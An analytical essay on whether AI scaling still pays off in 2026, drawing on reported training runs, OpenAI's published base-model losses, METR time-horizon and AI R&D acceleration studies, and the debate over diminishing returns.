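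The two explanations lead to different predictions. If pre-training had stopped producing worthwhile gains, companies should have used their new data centres for other things. If hardware was the problem, they should have returned to larger pre-training runs once the data centres opened and post-training became expensive. Epoch AI's researchers expected a return to larger runs. They thought post-training could not keep growing at its 2025 rate for much more than a year and that GPT-6 would need more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You did not expect a 10^27 FLOP run until 2027.

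### The return to larger runs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that its training took around 10^27 FLOP. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes him as calling this speculation based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. The figure is feasible, but so are many others. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 320,000 H100-equivalents, or 27% of the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

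Anthropic's next release provides somewhat better evidence that size mattered. Mythos Preview scored well above the company's previous capability trend and, according to leaked information, belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. Nine days later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. Models that a company releases days apart are more likely to share data and methods than models released a year apart, but these two may still have differed in both, since Mythos Preview could have included advances that came too late for Opus 4.7.

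Anthropic wrote that the gains it could identify came from human research rather than AI assistance. It had interviewed the people involved but would not describe the advance because the details were sensitive. Crediting human research implies that some method had improved, but Anthropic was addressing whether AI had accelerated the research and did not explain how much of the gain came from extra compute.

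When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and predicted extremely significant improvements in the medium term. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* also reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model as the result of two years of research.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 GPUs in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days. If these were Nvidia GB200-generation chips, each can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the run would have used between 8 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and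 up to twice that with 8-bit arithmetic.

That would make it roughly twice as large as Grok 4's run and 40 to 50 times as large as GPT-4's, but the reported details are uncertain. *GPT 6*, an independent tracker's page on the model, estimates that pre-training ran from about January to July 2026, which is closer to six months. Infobae's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion can't be used to check the size of the run, because it is the reported number of chip-hours multiplied by a rental price.

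Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that OpenAI's next model will use 400,000 GPUs. With the same chips and run length, that would mean four times the compute, which would cut reducible loss by about 22% under the corrected Chinchilla formula.

These runs count against the claim that companies had given up on pre-training. They don't prove that the larger runs were worth the money, because a company can misjudge an investment. To judge whether they were, it helps to know how well the models predicted text before post-training.

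### OpenAI's loss measurements

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki released the losses of the company's base models, meaning the models after pre-training and before post-training. He wanted other developers to do the same and to agree on limits to development based partly on this measure. Developers normally keep such figures secret, and he acknowledged that releasing them would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

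The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal codebase, held out of training. Each base model's score is its log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. The scores can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.97. They are far lower partly because code is more predictable than ordinary web text.

The table gives the main values. The last column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

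| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving major open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR. They fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, and the fit was best with the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. They left out one other model, an internal one that OpenAI had not released.

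Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, read the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In his view, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for the larger GPT-4.5, and pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

The published numbers support his description of the chart. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for 0.08, which leaves little further decline in the three years after GPT-4. The slow trend is therefore better described as one large step followed by a plateau than as steady improvement.

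### What the plateau hides

Pre-training methods may have improved during the plateau, since a developer can use a better method either to lower loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. By Obsolete's figures, processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. Some of that elevenfold fall came from cheaper hardware and competition. But if a base model matches GPT-4's loss at a fraction of the cost, pre-training has improved even though the chart is flat.

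GPT-4.5 is another reason not to take the plateau as a limit. Mowshowitz says it scores about the same as GPT-5.5. If he is right, OpenAI could already reach GPT-5.5's loss in early 2025 with a very large model, but it then released smaller models for most of a year. GPT-4.5 would then have been a commercial disappointment but not a failure of pre-training. The break in February 2026 would partly reflect OpenAI becoming able to offer that level of loss in a model worth selling.

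On this view, some of the 2026 acceleration is catching up. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and late 2026, to about 0.76. That averages 0.04 a year, about a quarter of the recent rate. From there, OpenAI would reach the 0.68 to 0.70 range in five or six months at the recent rate, but would need one and a half to two years at the average rate.

### Objections to the measurements

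A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could have distorted the early part of the chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o used o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. With a larger vocabulary, the same text usually splits into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, for example, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91.

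An uncorrected change of tokenizer would therefore make the models after GPT-4 look worse than they were and hide progress during the plateau. It would not explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested that laboratories report bits per byte instead, which would avoid the problem.

According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. Every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would shift all the scores together and distort the differences between them much less. A more serious risk is that researchers gradually fit their methods to the test by keeping whichever changes reduce loss on a small dataset. Some of the improvement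 would then be specific to that dataset.

Microsoft's result makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI let Microsoft test MAI-2 Base on the same code, and the model scored 0.819, close to the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used the same tokenizer. Another developer's model can evidently reach this range, but a single result can't confirm when OpenAI's progress accelerated or by how much.

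Testing only on code is itself a problem, because a company that adds more code to its training data will usually see loss on code fall faster than loss on other text. Newer models may also have learned about software libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, and says he chose the codebase because OpenAI relies on it most today. Measuring the same models' loss on general text would show whether the acceleration was specific to code.

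Perplexity's largest omission is the effect of post-training. Pachocki points out that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, greatly increases what it can do without reducing its perplexity. This matters because GPT-5 far outscored GPT-4 on benchmarks while base-model loss hardly moved. Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

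Pachocki nevertheless thinks that new abilities emerge mainly from lower loss. His best example is mathematics, where OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results after an upgrade to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz objects that many things improve together over time, so the correlation doesn't show that lower loss caused the results. Pachocki also says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He forecasts new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't say what they will be, which makes the forecast hard to test.

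### More compute or better methods

Tools such as code interpreters can't directly explain all of OpenAI's progress in 2026, because base-model loss also fell, and a base model has no tools when it predicts the next token of a file. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance, including that of Mythos, probably came from code interpreters, verification and other symbolic tools instead of larger models. Tools may well explain much of the improvement in finished products.

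Dividing the credit between compute and methods is much harder. Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, without separating the two. He gives automation a smaller share of the credit, but adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

A scaling law can convert the fall in loss into effective compute, but only by assuming a floor, the part of the loss that is irreducible. OpenAI does not know this floor for its code. The table shows how much more effective compute it would take to lower the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 for different floors, using the exponent of 0.18 from the corrected Chinchilla formula.

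| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at GPT-4 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 13 times |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | about 40 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | about 120 times |

If the 0.76 model used 50 times GPT-4's physical compute, near the top of the rough range for Astra, the extra compute alone would more than explain the improvement under any of the first three floors. With a floor of 0.65, better methods would have contributed a further factor of about 2.4. The exponent is also uncertain, because it comes from models that DeepMind trained on a broad mixture of text. If it were 0.10 for OpenAI's code, the last row would require about 5,400 times the effective compute, most of which would have to come from better methods.

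The measurements are therefore compatible with almost any division between the two. But they show that base models began improving quickly again around the time companies seem to have returned to larger training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that pre-training had stopped yielding gains. OpenAI could narrow the possibilities by disclosing the training compute of each of the 13 models, or by using GPT-4's recipe to train models at several larger sizes and measuring their loss on the same code.

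A similar series from another company would also help, but Anthropic has not published one. Mowshowitz suggests that securities law may be the reason, since the company is in a quiet period until 14 December 2026, following its stock-market listing.

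## Capability measurements and expert judgements

The typical probability that a base model gave to the correct token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the OpenAI model that began solving major open problems in mathematics. Post-training accounts for part of the difference in what the two models could do, but nobody could have predicted the rest from those percentages. Loss is an average over all tokens, so the value of a small fall in loss depends on which tokens the model now predicts better and how many of them it must get right in a row to complete a task.

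### From loss to ability

Suppose that one token in every hundred of a mathematical proof is a point where the model could go wrong, and that a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 90% to 99%. The average loss falls by 0.01 × ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.001, too little to notice on OpenAI's chart. But the chance of getting a proof with 50 such points right rises from 0.5% to 61%. The same 0.001 reduction from better predicting where people put commas would not make the proof any more likely to be right.

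Researchers can forecast loss much better than they can forecast abilities. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish the weak claim that error falls as a power law in compute from the strong claim that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They consider only the weak claim falsifiable, because the strong one does not predict exactly which abilities will appear or when.

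In its follow-up work on scaling, CSET tried to avoid the problem by projecting directly from a model's training budget to the share of coding problems it would pass. That projection is now mainly of historical interest. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026), scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in software projects, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Much of the progress in that period came from post-training and longer reasoning, which a curve based on training budgets could not have accounted for.

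### Why long tasks magnify small gains

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple formula for the effect. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes a task of H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this equal to one half and solving for H gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

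The last column of the table applies the same formula with a success rate of 99% instead of 50%.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | fewer than 1 |
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 80% to 90% adds fewer than four steps to the task length H, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 624. When errors are rare, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. Task length can therefore keep growing exponentially even as the gains in accuracy shrink. The same equation implies that any fixed error rate makes failure almost certain on a long enough task, and in 2023 the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that language models were doomed.

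The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. To see how real models behave, Sinha and colleagues designed a long task made up of simple steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

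The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and nearly all were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model got the whole sequence right less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. Larger models kept going considerably longer than smaller ones, even though there was almost no room for improvement on the first turn.

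Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters coped well with a long record if it was correct, but earlier errors still misled them. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning were not misled by earlier errors. So for models that answer directly, errors are not independent across turns, and long tasks are harder than the formula implies.

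Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 did no more than six without writing out its reasoning. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and Grok 4 did 384. According to Ho's comparison, GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, so the amount of training compute can't explain that ranking.

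This is good evidence that short tests can miss large differences. It's weaker evidence that returns to scale don't diminish, because Sinha and colleagues tested at most four model sizes from any one family and declined to fit a scaling law. They also acknowledge that success at such a task is necessary but not sufficient for real work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human expert roughly that long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips, it would have succeeded about half the time on every task. Long tasks are apparently hard partly because some contain steps a model cannot do at all, and greater reliability on the other steps doesn't help in those cases.

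### What the records show

Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index is a little like IQ in that its statistical model determines the size of a point, so a 14-point gain isn't literally more than twice as much intelligence gained as a 6-point gain.

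Epoch AI also checked whether capabilities had accelerated on four measures. On three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Several other accelerating curves also fitted the first three measures well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate.

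Time horizons have grown faster still. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023, the latter being about sevenfold growth a year. On the earlier, smaller set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, or 4.6-fold growth a year, so the estimated growth rate depends considerably on the choice of tasks.

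A sevenfold yearly increase in the horizon is far more than the scaling laws would predict if errors fell at the same rate as loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the effective compute would let models complete tasks only 1.5 times as long. If physical compute grew fivefold a year and methods improved tenfold, Ho's best guess, the horizon would only double each year. Either errors on these tasks fall much faster than the average loss, or models are learning to recover from their mistakes, which the formula assumes they can't do.

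Measurements of single models are rough. METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and a staff member wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A factor of two equals more than four months of progress at the recent rate. The leading models have also become too capable for the tests to measure reliably. When METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November update, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

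### METR's study of Anthropic

Public records leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with employees. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

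The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025, and included unreleased models, dating them by the day most employees got access. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newer unreleased models make it harder to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue this, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

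The interval is too narrow, however, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. An index like AECI also has to assume how much harder the very hard tasks are than the hard ones, and assuming a larger gap makes recent progress look faster. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

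METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But if Anthropic's compute grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, it could still have contributed as much progress each year as before, with something else supplying the extra. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because diminishing returns meant that inputs other than compute would have to increase remarkably to produce one.

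METR attributes the acceleration to AI now doing much of the research work. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. At that share, if the pace doubled, then without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace. METR stressed that the share was very uncertain and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Employees' own estimates were much higher, with respondents to informal polls saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if the real gain were only fourfold, a doubling of progress would imply steeply diminishing returns to research labour. Such diminishing returns are plausible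 because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for chips to run it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. It attributes the roughly twofold acceleration of the frontier in 2024 to OpenAI, whose models began improving faster when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration came from the same large-scale reinforcement learning, which benefited its models later. Nobody credited coding assistants with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not good enough at the time.

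This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, and METR listed an unusually slow early period at Anthropic as a reason it might be overestimating. But it would not explain why the loss of OpenAI's base models began falling faster in 2026, because that loss is measured before reinforcement learning. A second acceleration at either company would be hard to reconcile with this explanation.

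METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Readers can't properly check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

### What benchmarks miss

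METR's time horizons come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. The people whose times were used as the human baseline had little background knowledge of each task, so they resemble new freelancers more than employees who know the project. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

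The tests can also overstate models' abilities. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of METR's original suite, have public solutions, which models have almost certainly seen in training. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used. Memorised solutions would raise the measured horizons, but they would raise the growth rate only if newer models benefited more than older ones, which is possible but harder to show.

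Both problems affect the comparison between companies and between years. Developers now train on tasks that a program can grade, and the main indices measure performance on the same kind of task. This could explain why the Epoch index and the METR trend both accelerated in 2024, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Progress on work that is hard to grade may have been slower. However, METR also saw evidence that AECI had sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

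### The case that scaling is reaching its limits

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, questioned in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) whether bigger models are always better. She has since made the case more forcefully in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Her main evidence is that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She also argues, according to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not what a model can do.

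The second point is right, and the proof example shows why. The first supports a narrower conclusion than the title. A model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the 6 × N × D rule took more than twice as much compute as GPT-3. The smaller models also came later and had better data and methods. Hooker's examples show that a large model loses its advantage quickly, which is the catch-up effect that Scher measured, but they don't show that a company gets little from training a larger model with current methods.

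Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argue that models trained on modest budgets will eventually come close to the largest ones, because each further increase in compute helps the leader less. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives this some support. If one developer has as much compute as Chinchilla used and another has 100 times as much, the formula gives reducible losses of 0.157 and 0.069, a gap of 0.088. If both increase their compute a thousandfold, the gap shrinks to 0.026.

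Whether the smaller developer has caught up depends on how loss translates into ability. Its reducible loss is still 2.3 times the larger developer's, as it was at the start. If the length of task a model can complete depends on this ratio, as in Sinha's formula, the larger developer's model can still complete tasks 2.3 times as long. The MIT argument holds for tasks where performance depends on the absolute difference in loss, such as short questions that both models nearly always answer correctly, but it probably fails for long projects.

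Ilya Sutskever is arguing about what to scale when he tells Reuters that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", though he is often quoted as declaring that scaling is over. *Is AI progress slowing down?* reports that he also told Reuters the 2010s were the age of scaling and the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". He has since called it an age of research. The essay concluded that it was premature to declare model scaling dead, and the larger training runs of 2026 support that conclusion.

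The AI100 panel is harder to assign to either side. The headline of Constantin's article on the panel's November 2026 report is about scaling nearing its limits, but the panel's finding that the economic effects had yet to appear is about money, not capability. Stanford HAI introduces the same report as describing a technology that has outrun both expectations and governance, a description that would fit poorly if capabilities had stalled.

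### The case for continued returns

Stanford's AI Index 2026 found that models had overtaken human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, according to The Decoder. This is strong evidence of progress, but it doesn't show which input caused it. A sceptic such as Ord could accept every score and still argue that most of the improvement came from longer reasoning, which users pay for with each query.

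Laboratory leaders know more about the inputs but have an interest in sounding optimistic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, nonetheless responded cautiously to METR's findings. He agreed that AI was making the company's research faster but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In September 2026 Dario Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. He probably would not have done so if he thought diminishing returns were about to slow it anyway. OpenAI told reporters it was making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

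Past forecasts are one way to check such judgements. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on earlier questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

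That is a good reason not to dismiss company leaders merely because they profit from optimism. It is weaker evidence about diminishing returns, because a forecaster can be wrong about the speed of progress and right about what each additional chip contributes. The record also covers only eighteen months, and a surprise about reasoning models would have made many of the forecasts wrong at once.

### Capability and economic return

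Revenue is the most direct evidence of what customers think better models are worth. Earlier in 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to then. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion in July.

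Part of that acceleration comes from a shift toward faster-growing companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two such companies start with equal revenue, their total grows nearly sevenfold in the first year and more than eightfold in the second, even though neither company's growth has sped up. Likewise, a capability index accelerates when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

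A company can also sell far more while earning a poor return on its chips. Sinha and colleagues argue that the value lies in long tasks, since employers mostly pay people for their time. If so, a sevenfold yearly increase in the length of tasks a model can complete should make it worth much more. But customers may need far more than 50% reliability. In Sinha's formula, a model that completes 693 steps half the time completes only 10 steps 99% of the time. A programmer with good automatic tests can discard the failures and still use the model for the longer tasks, while a company that has to check every result by hand may get little benefit until the model can reliably complete more steps.
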